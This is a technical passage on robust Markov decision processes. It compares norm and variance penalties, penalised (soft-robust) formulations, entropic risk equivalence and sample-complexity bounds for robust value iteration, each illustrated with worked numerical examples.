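The penalty depends on the stored value table V and not on P0, so samples are needed only to estimate the mean of V under P0. For a fixed V, a single draw s' from P0 therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the worst case, V(s') − β·κ_q(V). Among the sets considered so far, only contamination had this property.

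### Equal radii leave the policy unchanged

The penalty is easy to estimate because κ_q depends only on the value function, but this also limits its effect on the policy. If β is the same for every state-action pair, the penalty γβ·κ_q(V) is the same in every entry of the Q-table. Subtracting it shifts all values equally, which changes neither κ_q nor the action with the largest Q-value. The iteration therefore produces the nominal value table minus γβ·κ_q/(1−γ), with the nominal optimal policy.

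*Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) gives another view of the same fact by showing that the worst kernel is a rank-one perturbation of the nominal one. The perturbation has the same direction at every state-action pair, and its size is proportional to the radius. For example, an L1 adversary always moves probability from the best state in the whole MDP to the worst one.

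An (s,a)-rectangular penalty of this kind changes the policy only if its radii differ between state-action pairs. One reason for them to differ is estimation error, since the transition distribution is less certain for a pair with few observations. A radius that shrinks like 1/√n with the number n of observations steers the policy away from rarely tried actions. Kumar and colleagues point out that reversing the sign of the penalty turns it into a bonus for those actions, which closely resembles the bonus in the exploration algorithm UCB-VI. To choose radii for the sim-to-real gap, the user would have to judge which actions the simulator models badly.

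### Sharing a budget across actions

An s-rectangular adversary has one budget β_s for all actions in a state. Suppose it spends b(a) of this budget on action a. The expected next value after that action falls by b(a)·κ_q(V), and the average over the policy falls by Σ π(a)·b(a)·κ_q(V). The L_p norm of the spending vector may not exceed β_s, so Hölder's inequality again gives the largest possible total. The value of the policy's next step is

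Σ π(a)·[r(s,a) + γ·E0[V]] − γβ_s·κ_q(V)·‖π_s‖_q.

With L1 noise, ‖π_s‖_q is the probability of the most likely action. Choosing between two equally good actions with equal probability, instead of always taking the same one, lowers it from 1 to 1/2, which is why randomising halved the damage in the earlier two-action example.

Derman and colleagues had a version of this formula with ‖V‖ in place of κ_q(V), and they left the choice of the best policy to a separate projection routine. Kumar and colleagues solve for it directly. Let Q(a) be the nominal update for action a and write σ_s = γβ_s·κ_q(V) for the penalty before it is multiplied by the policy norm. The robust value x of the state solves

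Σ over actions with Q(a) > x of (Q(a) − x)^p = σ_s^p,

and the best policy picks each of those actions with probability proportional to (Q(a) − x)^(p−1). The left side falls as x rises, so a binary search between max Q − σ_s and max Q finds the solution.

Suppose a state has three actions with nominal updates 7.4, 7.0 and 5.0, and σ_s = 1. With L1 noise, x = 6.7, since (7.4 − 6.7) + (7.0 − 6.7) = 1, and the policy picks the first two actions with probability 0.5 each. Always picking the first action would give only 6.4. With L2 noise, x is about 6.52 and the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35. In both cases the policy never picks the third action, whereas a policy with an entropy bonus gives every action some probability. With L∞ noise, ‖π_s‖_q is the sum of the action probabilities, which is always 1, so randomising does not reduce the penalty and the best policy always picks the first action.

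Unlike the (s,a)-rectangular penalty, this one can change the policy even when all states have the same radius.

### When probabilities would fall below zero

The corrected set makes the noise sum to zero, but it doesn't keep P0 + c from going negative. Kumar and colleagues assume that the radii are small enough to prevent this. In the running example with a total variation radius of 0.6, which is an L1 radius of 1.2, the penalty formula gives 7.4 − 1.2·5 = 1.4. The true worst case is 1.8. The formula moves 0.6 of probability out of the state worth 10, which has only 0.5, and leaves it with a probability of −0.1. (The figure of 1.4 also appeared as the total variation dual with its cap fixed at 10. The penalty formula is that dual without the search for a better cap.)

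For an L1 ball, the formula is exact at a given state-action pair if the highest-valued state has nominal probability of at least β/2. Few pairs in a large MDP meet this condition. Kumar and colleagues timed their method on random MDPs with up to 100 states and a radius of 0.1. With 100 states, a transition probability averages 0.01, but the condition requires a probability of at least 0.05 for the highest-valued state. If a pair can't reach that state, the formula gives too low a value at every positive radius, unless all states have the same value.

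The 2023 paper generally ignores the non-negativity constraints and acknowledges that the set therefore "may include absurd models" and that the policies may be needlessly conservative. The values do come out too low because the set is too large, but the policy can also be not conservative enough. For example, we can compare the running example with a safe action that has the same reward and leads to the state worth 6 with certainty, when the adversary can move up to 0.4 of probability.

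| Action | Nominal mean | Penalty formula | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky: 10, 6 or 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 7.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Safe: 6 with certainty | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |

The formula is correct for the risky action, but it also penalizes the safe action for losing a chance at 10, which that action never had. The safe action is the robust choice, but value iteration with the penalty selects the risky one, as it would without the penalty.

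Negative probabilities also break the convergence guarantee. The γ-contraction argument relies on expectations under a probability distribution. If P0 + c has negative entries, the sum of its absolute values can reach 1 + β for L1 noise, so the bound on the contraction factor rises from γ to γ(1+β). The update can also stop being monotone, because raising the value of the best state lowers the result when that state's nominal probability is below β/2.

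Derman and colleagues met both problems in the uncorrected version and avoided them by explicitly limiting the radius β. One part of the limit ensures contraction, which for L1 noise requires β below (1−γ)/γ, or about 0.11 at γ = 0.9. The other part ensures monotonicity. They write it as a minimum over pairs of unit vectors and say that its meaning is unclear, but it equals the smallest transition probability out of the state. If the radius is below that, no transition probability can become negative. In a grid world where each move reaches only neighbouring cells, most transition probabilities are zero, so their condition allows no uncertainty in the transitions.

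### Forbidden transitions

In such a grid world, a jump across the board is impossible under any plausible transition kernel. Kumar and colleagues therefore fix the noise at zero for forbidden next states and measure the spread of the value function over the remaining ones. For L1 noise, the penalty at each state-action pair is β times half the gap between the highest and lowest values among its allowed next states.

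This restriction makes the penalty depend on the action. At β = 0.2, the running example still has a penalty of 1.0. The second state-action pair from earlier, which leads to the states worth 10 and 6 but never to the state worth 0, now has a penalty of 0.2·2 = 0.4 and a worst case of 8.0. The safe action has no penalty. With the restriction, equal radii can change the policy, favouring actions whose possible outcomes are close in value.

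The general formula in the paper sets the values of forbidden states to zero and then applies κ_q to the whole table, so those zeros count towards the spread. For the second pair, this would bring the penalty back to 1.0, contradicting the paper's L1 formula, which uses only the allowed states. The correct procedure for any norm is to delete the forbidden entries before finding the nearest constant.

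Forbidding every transition that the simulator doesn't produce leaves the policy unprotected against outcomes missing from the simulator, as a KL or chi-square set does. For L1 noise, the user can avoid this by adding unmodelled bad states to the list of allowed states. This doesn't create negative probabilities, because the adversary only takes probability from the best allowed state and only adds it to the worst. If the safe action's list includes the state worth 0 as well as the state worth 6, its penalty at β = 0.2 is 0.6, and the resulting value of 5.4 is the exact total variation worst case.

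### How much time the penalty saves

In published tests, using a penalty was much faster than solving a minimisation problem in every update. On a 5×5 grid world, Derman and colleagues evaluated a fixed policy in 0.02 seconds with their penalty. A method that solved the minimisation problems took 54.8 seconds, and ordinary evaluation took 0.008 seconds. With 100 states and 20 actions, Kumar and colleagues found that value iteration with the L1 penalty took about 1.5 times as long as non-robust value iteration, while solving each L1 minimum as a linear program took almost 17,000 times as long.

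Both comparisons are with general-purpose optimisation. The total variation dual solves the same L1 problem with little computation and never produces negative probabilities. If the program stores a transition table, the dual is the better choice for an (s,a)-rectangular L1 set, since the penalty saves little time and can be wrong. The penalty is more useful for a learner that keeps only Q-values, because a single draw gives an unbiased estimate. It is also more useful for s-rectangular sets, where, with only 50 states, linear programming took up to 4.9 million times as long as non-robust value iteration.

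### The variance penalty for small KL sets

For KL sets the penalty comes from an approximation. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, start from the small-radius approximation given earlier, which they take from a 2016 paper by Lam:

min E[V] = E0[V] − √(2δ·Var0(V)) + a remainder of order δ.

They drop the remainder and use the rest as a surrogate operator. In the running example the surrogate is slightly optimistic, and its error grows with δ over the three radii from the earlier KL table.

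| δ | Exact KL worst case | Mean minus √(2δ·variance) | Error | Wang and Zhang's bound, δ·span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013 | 6.88 | 6.89 | 0.015 | 0.13 |
| 0.050 | 6.37 | 6.42 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.273 | 4.86 | 5.11 | 0.25 | 2.73 |

The error is roughly proportional to δ, as the expansion predicts, and is about a tenth of the bound Wang and Zhang prove for a single update. The span in that bound is the difference between the highest and lowest values, which is 10 here.

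The surrogate is optimistic when the values have a long lower tail, because the next term in the expansion then lowers the worst case. With a long upper tail, that term raises it. Rare disasters are the most dangerous case. Suppose an action leads to the state worth 0 with probability 0.001 and otherwise to the state worth 10. With δ = 0.05, a KL adversary can raise the probability of the disaster to about 0.023, which lowers the mean by 0.22, while the variance penalty is only 0.10.

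A rare success produces the opposite error. Suppose an action leads to the state worth 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise to the state worth 0, so the value of the next state has mean 1 and standard deviation 3. At δ = 0.05, the surrogate is 0.05, while the exact worst case is 0.21. At δ = 0.1, the surrogate is −0.34, which is below the value of every state. Once δ exceeds about 0.056, raising the value of the successful outcome lowers the surrogate.

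These failures have the same cause as those of the norm penalties. The formula E0[V] − √(2δ·Var0(V)) is exactly the chi-square worst case with ρ = 2δ, provided that the linear rescaling behind it leaves no probability negative. That condition is

√(2δ)·(highest reachable value − nominal mean) ≤ standard deviation,

where the highest value is taken over the next states that the simulator can reach from the pair. In the running example it holds up to δ ≈ 0.71, and for the rare success it fails above 0.056.

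The user can therefore check a finished run without knowing the exact KL solution. If the final value table satisfies the condition at every state-action pair, the surrogate and the chi-square operator agree at that table, and the table is the exact robust solution for a chi-square set with radius 2δ. A user with no strong reason to prefer KL to chi-square then has no approximation error.

Unlike κ_q, the variance depends on P0 and differs between actions even when the radius is the same everywhere. With equal rewards, the risky action in the example loses its advantage over the safe one once √(2δ·9.64) exceeds 1.4, which happens at δ ≈ 0.10.

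The dependence on P0 also makes the penalty harder to estimate. The nominal means of V and V² determine the penalty, but its square root makes an estimate from a single draw biased. Wang and Zhang therefore keep running averages of V and V² in an algorithm that uses one draw per update. If the frequencies are stored, the penalty can be calculated directly from them. The 1,000 draws used earlier give a variance of 9.78 and, at δ = 0.05, a penalised value of 6.43. This differs from the surrogate's true value of 6.42 by about 0.01, an error that more draws would reduce. More draws would not reduce the difference of 0.05 between the surrogate and the KL worst case.

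### Error and convergence over many sweeps

Value iteration repeats the approximation in every sweep. Let U be the Q-table that the surrogate operator leaves unchanged and Q* the exact robust one. Applying the robust Bellman operator to both tables brings them closer by a factor of γ. The two operators, applied to the same table U, differ by at most γδ·span(U). Together these facts give

‖U − Q*‖ ≤ γ·‖U − Q*‖ + γδ·span(U), and therefore ‖U − Q*‖ ≤ γδ·span(U)/(1−γ),

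where ‖U − Q*‖ is the largest difference in any entry. At γ = 0.9, the bound for the whole iteration is ten times the bound for one update.

The argument requires U to exist, which Wang and Zhang guarantee by showing that the surrogate is a contraction when γ(1+√(2δ)) is below 1. If two value tables differ by at most d in any state, their nominal means differ by at most d. Their standard deviations also differ by at most d, because the gap between two standard deviations never exceeds the standard deviation of the difference. The penalty multiplies the gap in standard deviations by √(2δ), so after discounting by γ, the surrogate's outputs differ by at most γ(1+√(2δ))d.

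This condition is strict for long horizons.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Largest δ with guaranteed contraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.092 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.0062 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.0014 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.00005 |

At γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.0014, the guaranteed error is only 2.7 per cent of the span, but the protection is also small, because the adversary can raise the probability of an event from 0.100 to only about 0.116. The guarantee covers the example's δ = 0.05 at only one of the four discount factors, 0.7.

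The contraction condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Wang and Zhang describe it as conservative. They tested the surrogate on an inventory problem with stock levels from −5 to 10, orders of up to 5 units and random demand of up to 4 units. For δ between 0.01 and 0.5, the surrogate solution's distance from the exact one grew roughly linearly with δ, and faster at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0.7. At γ = 0.9, every δ tested violated the contraction condition. One inventory problem is not enough to establish that the surrogate always behaves this well, but the link to chi-square sets explains why it often should. The factor γ(1+√(2δ)) allows for the worst possible pair of value tables. Between tables that satisfy the non-negativity condition at every state-action pair, the surrogate is the chi-square robust Bellman operator and contracts by γ, whatever the value of δ.

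## Penalising departure from the nominal model instead of limiting it

For a KL set, the variance penalty avoids the search over the dual variable λ, but only by approximating the worst case. Yang and colleagues avoid this search by changing the problem itself. Their adversary has no radius and may pick any transition kernel, but at every step the decision maker receives a payment of λ times the divergence from the nominal kernel. The user fixes λ in advance. The penalised value of a policy is

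min over P of E_P[ Σ γ^t·( r(s_t,a_t) + γλ·D(P,P0) ) ],

where D(P,P0) is the divergence between the two next-state distributions at (s_t,a_t). The adversary wants this total to be small, so it departs from the nominal kernel only where the damage exceeds the payment. A large λ makes departures expensive and brings the policy close to the non-robust one.

The running example (values 10, 6 and 0 with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1) shows the trade-off for KL with λ = 10.81.

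| Adversary's distribution | Mean value | KL divergence | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500, 0.400, 0.100 | 7.40 | 0 | 0 | 7.40 |
| 0.433, 0.424, 0.143 | 6.88 | 0.013 | 0.14 | 7.02 |
| 0.376, 0.435, 0.189 | 6.37 | 0.050 | 0.54 | 6.91 |
| 0.235, 0.418, 0.347 | 4.86 | 0.273 | 2.95 | 7.81 |

The distribution in the third row has the lowest possible total. It is also the worst distribution in the KL set with δ = 0.05, where the worst-case value is 6.37. The penalised value is 6.91, which is higher by the penalty λδ = 0.54.

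A hard limit is a special case of this formulation. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, recover the ordinary robust MDP by making the penalty zero inside the uncertainty set and infinite outside it. They recommend a finite penalty when the user has no explicit set. Yang and colleagues call the same model "penalised", Zhang and colleagues call it "soft robust", and Tang, Liu and Xu (2024) call it "robust regularised" in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization*, where they give the transition kernels and the penalty a linear structure. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) treats both the limited and the penalised form for a learner that gathers its own trajectories.

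### The update and its dual

The penalised version of the robust Bellman update is

Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ · min over P of { E_P[V] + λ·D(P,P0) }.

The penalised Bellman operator is a γ-contraction for every λ and every divergence. The earlier proof for the robust Bellman operator compares two value functions under the same distribution p, so the penalty λ·D(p,P0) appears in both totals and cancels. The rest of the proof is unchanged. The variance surrogate has a contraction guarantee only for small radii. Yang and colleagues also prove that the iteration converges to the highest penalised value any policy can achieve, and Zhang and colleagues show that a deterministic policy attains it.

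The general dual given earlier for a limited divergence has two variables, λ and η. With λ fixed and the radius gone, only η remains:

min over P of { E_P[V] + λ·D(P,P0) } = max over η of { η − λ·E0[f*((η − V)/λ)] }.

For three common divergences this simplifies further.

| Divergence | Penalised worst case | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| KL | −λ·log E0[exp(−V/λ)] | 6.91 at λ = 10.81 |
| Chi-square | max over η of { η − λ − E0[max(η − V, 0)²]/(4λ) } | 6.91 at λ = 4.91 |
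| Total variation | E0[min(V, V_min + λ)] | 6.40 at λ = 8 |

In the chi-square row, η is shifted by 2λ to shorten the formula. If λ is at least half the gap between the highest reachable value and the nominal mean (1.3 in the example), the chi-square maximum equals E0[V] − Var0(V)/(4λ). The loss is then proportional to the variance, whereas with a chi-square radius it is proportional to the standard deviation. In the example, λ = 4.91 gives the same worst distribution as the radius ρ = 0.1. KL needs a λ about twice as large for a similar distribution, so a user who changes the divergence has to choose λ again.

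The total variation formula needs no search, but it is a poor substitute for a small radius. Moving one unit of probability from state s' to the worst state lowers the mean by V(s') − V_min and adds a penalty of λ. The adversary therefore empties every state worth more than V_min + λ and leaves the others alone. In the example, it does nothing when λ is above 10, and just below 10 it moves all 0.5 out of the best state. A radius of σ = 0.1 moves 0.1, which the penalised adversary can match only at λ = 10, where moving any amount from 0 to 0.5 gives the same total.

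### Why a fixed λ helps a learner that updates from single draws

A learner that adjusts λ and η after each draw can't easily use the two-variable dual. For a chi-square set, a draw s' gives these slopes:

- in η: 1 − max(η − V(s'), 0)/(2λ)
- in λ: max(η − V(s'), 0)²/(4λ²) − 1 − ρ

Both grow without bound as λ approaches zero. If η = 10 and the draw is the state worth 0, the slope in λ is about 24 at λ = 1, about 2,500 at λ = 0.1 and about 250,000 at λ = 0.01. When λ is this small, a single draw can push the estimate far from the solution, and Yang and colleagues conclude that they cannot guarantee convergence for the constrained form.

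The learner can't keep λ away from zero, because the best λ is often zero. When the adversary's best rescaling leaves no probability negative, the best λ for a chi-square set is ½·√(Var0(V)/ρ), which shrinks as the next-state values become more equal. It is zero for any action whose outcome is certain, and for every state-action pair in the first sweep if the iteration starts from a table of zeros.

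With λ fixed, only the slope in η matters. Yang and colleagues show that the best η lies in a bounded interval where the absolute slope is at most 1 + 1/(λ(1−γ)). At γ = 0.9, this limit is 3 for λ = 5 and 21 for λ = 0.5. A very small λ is therefore still difficult, and their Q-learning algorithm trained badly on a single trajectory at λ = 0.5. Jiao and Li add that the algorithm's proven error rate of t^(−1/3) after t steps is slower than the t^(−1/2) of ordinary Q-learning.

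### The KL penalty as aversion to risk

The earlier derivation of the KL dual still applies when λ is fixed. The adversary's best choice is again the exponential tilt, and only the term −λδ, which came from the radius, drops out. The update becomes

Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) − γλ·log E0[exp(−V/λ)].

This update needs no search over λ. The 1,000 draws used earlier give a plug-in estimate of 6.915 in the running example, and the true value is 6.907.

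The formula long predates its use in robust MDPs. Its negative is the entropic risk measure, for which *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Howard and Matheson (1972). A risk-averse decision maker trusts the model but prefers steady outcomes, and the exponential reflects this preference by giving bad outcomes extra weight. For large λ, the formula is close to E0[V] − Var0(V)/(2λ).

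Zhang and colleagues prove a more general equivalence for convex risk measures. Such a measure is no higher for one position than for another that is worse in every outcome, falls by m when every outcome improves by m, and is never higher for a mixture of two positions than the average of their risks. A classical duality theorem shows that every such measure is the worst case, over probability distributions, of expected loss minus a penalty that depends on the distribution. When the robust problem uses this penalty, it has the same values and optimal policies as the risk-sensitive problem. A given λ can therefore represent either distrust of the simulator or dislike of variable outcomes. The policy also gives up some expected reward to avoid gambles whose probabilities the simulator has exactly right.

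The equivalence holds when the risk measure is applied at every step. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) contrasts this recursive approach with a static one, which applies the measure once to the total discounted reward. The static approach multiplies the rewards remaining after t steps by γ^t, which has the same effect as dividing λ by γ^t. At γ = 0.9, a λ of 5 acts like a λ of 41 after 20 steps, so the decision maker grows less cautious merely because time has passed. Under the recursive approach, some optimal policy uses the same deterministic rule at every step.

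One difficulty remains for learners that use single draws. The logarithm stands outside the expectation, so inserting one draw gives a biased estimate. Zhang and colleagues get round this by storing the expectation itself, Z(s,a) = E0[exp(−V/λ)], instead of Q(s,a) and recovering Q as r − γλ·log Z. The update for Z is

Z(s,a) ← E0[ exp( −max over a' of { r(s',a') − γλ·log Z(s',a') } / λ ) ].

The expectation is now outermost, so each draw from the simulator gives an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side.

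### How far the two formulations are equivalent

Yang and colleagues prove that the limited and penalised forms can reach the same optimal value, averaged over a fixed distribution of initial states. For each radius, some λ gives the same average, and for each λ, some radius does.

The proof uses the intermediate value theorem. As λ grows from zero to infinity, the penalised average rises continuously towards the nominal value, starting from the value obtained when the adversary always picks the worst reachable next state. As the radius shrinks to zero, the constrained average covers the same range, so every value that one form reaches has a match in the other. When the radius is large enough for the adversary to always force the worst reachable next state, the match generally needs λ = 0, although the theorem is stated for positive λ.

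The theorem gives no formula for λ. The penalised average never falls as λ grows, so bisection would find the matching λ, but this requires already knowing the constrained value. The match also covers only the average value under one initial distribution. A different distribution may need a different λ, and the values in individual states can still differ.

The penalised and constrained problems can also have the same value but different worst distributions. In the running example, λ = 10.81 reproduces the worst distribution for δ = 0.05 but gives a value of 6.91 instead of 6.37. Lowering λ to 5.60 brings the penalised value down to 6.37, but the worst distribution then has probabilities 0.261, 0.427 and 0.312. Its divergence from the nominal distribution is 0.21, more than four times δ.

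The theorem equates only the values of the two forms, although Tang and colleagues describe it as showing that their robust policies are equivalent for a suitable λ, and report such agreement in two simulated environments. The policies can differ at every λ. Suppose two states each offer a choice between a gamble and a certain outcome with the same immediate reward. Every outcome is an absorbing state, which the process never leaves, so its value is fixed. The chi-square radius ρ is 0.1.

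| Choice | Gamble (equal odds) | Certain outcome | Gamble's worst case at ρ = 0.1 | Penalised form takes the gamble if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 8 or 2 | 3.8 | 4.05 | λ > 1.875 |
| Second state | 6 or 4 | 4.8 | 4.68 | λ > 1.25 |

The constrained policy takes the first gamble and refuses the second. To copy it, λ would have to be above 1.875 and below 1.25.

The disagreement arises because a fixed λ corresponds to a different radius at each state-action pair. With KL and λ = 10.81, the adversary moves to a divergence of 0.050 in the running example. At the second pair from earlier, which leads to the states worth 10 and 6 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, it moves only to 0.017. The next-state values vary less there, so a departure with the same penalty lowers the expected value less. Compared with a common radius, a common λ makes the policy relatively more cautious about actions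 whose next-state values vary widely.

In exchange, the penalised value guarantees a minimum value under every kernel, including those outside any chosen set. By the definition of the minimum, a policy's actual value under a kernel P is at least its penalised value minus λ times the expected discounted sum of divergences. If the divergence is at most δ everywhere, the deduction is at most γλδ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, λ = 10.81 and δ = 0.05, this is 4.9, almost half the possible range of values, so the guarantee is weak when the real kernel departs from the nominal one at every step. If only a tenth of the discounted steps involve a departure, the deduction is about 0.5. The bound holds for every λ, so a user with a radius in mind can run the penalised iteration at several values of λ and keep the policy with the highest guaranteed value.

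### How many draws the penalised form needs

For the chi-square penalty, Yang and colleagues bound the error of value iteration on observed frequencies. With n draws from a generative model at each state-action pair, the error in the optimal penalised value is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

max{ 1/(λ(1−γ)²), λ } / ( (1−γ)·√n ).

Setting this equal to ε, solving for n and multiplying by SA gives a sufficient number of draws. They also prove a lower bound on the number of draws that any algorithm needs on some MDPs. The bound has one form when λ is below about 1−γ and another when it is above. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors and takes γ close to 1.

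| λ | Draws that suffice | Draws that any algorithm needs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1−γ | SA / (λ²(1−γ)⁶ε²) | SA·λ² / ((1−γ)³ε²) |
| From 1−γ to 1/(1−γ) | SA / (λ²(1−γ)⁶ε²) | SA·λ / ((1−γ)²ε²) |
| Above 1/(1−γ) | SA·λ² / ((1−γ)²ε²) | SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) |

A two-state MDP explains the change near λ = 1−γ. The first state gives a reward of 1 and continues with probability p. Otherwise the process fails and moves permanently to a second state with no reward. When λ is below about 1−γ, the adversary always forces immediate failure, and the value of the first state is 1 + γλp/(1−p). The learner needs p only to calculate the penalty, and a small λ reduces the effect of any error in p. When λ is larger, the adversary raises the probability of failure without making it certain, so the value depends more on p. The sample requirement then grows with λ until it reaches (1−γ)^(−3), the rate for ordinary MDPs.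 The lower bound for a chi-square radius has the same form as the last two rows with 1/ρ in place of λ, which is why Yang and colleagues call the two forms statistically equivalent.

The two bounds are close only when λ is near 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, they differ by a factor of 10 at λ = 10 and by a factor of ten million at λ = 0.1. For large λ, the upper bound must be too loose, since it keeps growing even as the problem approaches an ordinary MDP.

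An experiment by Yang and colleagues also suggests that a small λ makes estimation easier. On a chain of 10 states with γ = 0.9 and 1,000 draws per pair, the error rose as they increased λ from 0.5 to 10. This supports the lower bound only to a limited extent, because the chain extends the MDP used to prove the bound. With its constants included, the bound also stops growing at λ ≈ 0.56, below all but one of the values they tested.

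For the KL penalty, a small λ makes estimation much harder. Zhang and colleagues' bound for fixed datasets contains the square of λ·exp(1/(λ(1−γ))). The unsquared factor is smallest at λ = 1/(1−γ), and they recommend a λ of that order. At γ = 0.9, it is about 27 at λ = 10 and about 22,000 at λ = 1. More recently, *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* derived bounds for a generative model. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* then refined the upper bound for Mortensen and Talebi's algorithm, which is value iteration with a plug-in estimate.

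Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the exponential growth is real or a product of their proof, but a small example shows that some of it is real. Suppose an action always leads to a state worth 10, so its penalised value is 10. If the action instead leads to a disaster worth 0 with probability exp(−10/λ), the penalised value falls by about λ·log 2. At λ = 1 the fall is 0.69, and the disaster appears about once in 22,000 draws, so a learner with a few thousand draws will usually miss it. At λ = 10 the probability is 0.37, and a handful of draws reveals the disaster.

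## Running value iteration on an estimated model

The simplest way to use any of these updates with a generative model is to estimate the nominal kernel once and then run robust value iteration as if the estimate were exact. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2021) calls this method robust empirical value iteration.

### The procedure

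The user chooses an uncertainty set and its radius, the number N of draws per state-action pair, and the number K of sweeps. The program then works as follows.

1. At each state-action pair, call the simulator N times and count how often each next state occurs.
2. Divide the counts by N to get the empirical kernel P̂(s'|s,a).
3. Set every Q(s,a) to 0.
4. For every state, compute V(s) = max over a of Q(s,a), and find the lowest value V_min.
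5. At each pair, write the dual form with P̂ in place of P0 and maximise it over the dual variable. Call the result m̂(s,a).
6. Replace every Q(s,a) with r(s,a) + γ·m̂(s,a).
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until K sweeps are complete.
8. In each state, return the action with the largest Q-value.

Step 5 searches over the cap α for total variation and over λ for KL. With a KL penalty instead of a radius, the step only evaluates a formula.

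The empirical kernel has S²A entries. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 10 million numbers, or 80 megabytes at eight bytes each. With 100,000 states and the same 10 actions, it is 800 gigabytes. Each state-action pair has at most N non-zero entries, so storing only those saves substantial memory if N is well below S or if each pair has few possible next states.

Once the value table is sorted, a total variation sweep takes about S²A steps, or 10 million in the smaller problem. A KL sweep computes a few hundred million exponentials because it searches over λ at each state-action pair.

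The NSA draws from step 1 can be reused in every later run with a different radius or type of uncertainty set. Chen and colleagues count this kind of reuse among the main advantages of model-based methods, though these methods require more memory and computation.

### How an error in one update spreads

Let m(V) be the true worst-case mean of a value table V at some state-action pair, and m̂(V) the mean that the program computes there. Write e(V) for the largest difference between the two over all pairs. Let Q* be the exact robust solution, with value table V*, and let Q̂, with value table V̂, be the table to which the program's iteration converges. We can bound the distance between them as we did for the variance surrogate. When m̂ is the exact worst case over a set centred on P̂, the program's update brings Q̂ and Q* closer by a factor of γ, and at V* it differs from the exact update by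 at most γ·e(V*). Therefore

‖Q̂ − Q*‖ ≤ γ·e(V*)/(1−γ).

Stopping after K sweeps adds an error ‖Q_K − Q̂‖ of at most γ^K/(1−γ), because the iteration starts from zero and no value exceeds 1/(1−γ).

These bounds concern Q-values, but the user wants a good policy. Suppose a table is wrong by at most x in every entry. The action that looks best can then be worse than the truly best one by up to 2x, since the table may overrate the first by x and underrate the second by x. The policy can lose this amount at every step, so its total loss is at most 2x/(1−γ). Panaganti and Kalathil adapt this result from a 1994 paper by Singh and Yee on ordinary MDPs. Inserting the two Q-value errors for x gives

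loss ≤ 2γ·e(V*)/(1−γ)² + 2γ^K/(1−γ)².

At γ = 0.9, this multiplies the error e(V*) by 180. We can do better by noticing that the returned policy is nearly optimal in the estimated model. The loss V* − V^π, where V^π is the policy's true robust value, splits into V* − V̂ and V̂ − V^π. The first part is at most γ·e(V*)/(1−γ). In the second part, the policy gives up at most 2‖Q_K − Q̂‖ per step by choosing actions from an unfinished table, and replacing m̂ with m costs another γ·e(V̂) per step. Adding everything up,

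loss ≤ γ·(e(V*) + e(V̂))/(1−γ) + 2γ^K/(1−γ)².

If e(V*) and e(V̂) are equal, the estimation errors now have a combined factor of 18. The square of the effective horizon now appears only in the stopping term, which a few more sweeps can make as small as we like.

A surrogate operator adds its error to e(V). The variance penalty for KL was off by 0.05 in the running example at δ = 0.05. If it were off by that much at every pair, and the surrogate operator still contracted by γ, the loss bound would increase by as much as 0.9 at γ = 0.9.

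Stopping the search over the dual variable early has a larger effect. If each maximisation falls short by up to τ, the final table can be off by γτ/(1−γ), and choosing actions from it multiplies this by 2/(1−γ), giving 180τ at γ = 0.9. A one-dimensional search can make τ tiny with little computation, and for total variation the sorted pass finds the exact maximum.

### From draws to a bound on the error

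Concentration inequalities bound e(V) by limiting how far an average of independent draws is likely to be from its expectation. For values between 0 and 1/(1−γ), Hoeffding's inequality states that the average of N draws differs from its mean by more than

(1/(1−γ))·√(log(2/p)/(2N))

with probability at most p. This applies directly to the ordinary update with a fixed value table.

For total variation, the term σ(α − V_min) is the same in the true and the estimated dual, so the two worst-case values differ by at most the largest error in the mean of min(V, α) over all caps α. That mean is the area under the curve Pr(V > x) from x = 0 to x = α, so its error is at most the range of the values times the largest gap between the observed and true curves. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds that gap for all x at once, so we do not need a separate bound for each cap, and the resulting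 formula is the same as Hoeffding's. To cover all SA state-action pairs together, we replace p with p/(SA).

This argument applies to e(V*), because V* does not depend on the draws, but not to e(V̂), because the program computes V̂ from the same draws it uses to estimate the means. When we choose a table of values after seeing the draws, its observed mean can be far from its true mean. Suppose a pair leads to 1,000 equally likely next states and we draw 1,000 times. If we assign 10 to every state that occurred and 0 to the rest, the observed mean is 10, but the true mean is about 6.3.

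Panaganti and Kalathil deal with this by proving a bound that holds for every possible value table at once. They lay a fine grid over the set of tables, apply Hoeffding's inequality at each grid point and add up the failure probabilities. With values from 0 to 10 and a spacing of 0.001, each state has about 10,000 grid values, so 1,000 states have about 10^4000 grid tables. The required N grows with the logarithm of this number, which is 1,000 times the logarithm of 10,000, and that 1,000 is the extra factor of S.

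The grid includes many tables that value iteration could never produce, such as the one built from the observed states above. A finer argument uses a technique from the analysis of ordinary MDPs. The draws at a state s affect the values of the other states only through the value of s. If we fix that value at some number u and solve for all other states using only their own draws, the solution V_u doesn't depend on the draws at s. When u = V̂(s), V_u equals V̂, because both satisfy the same equations, which have only one solution.

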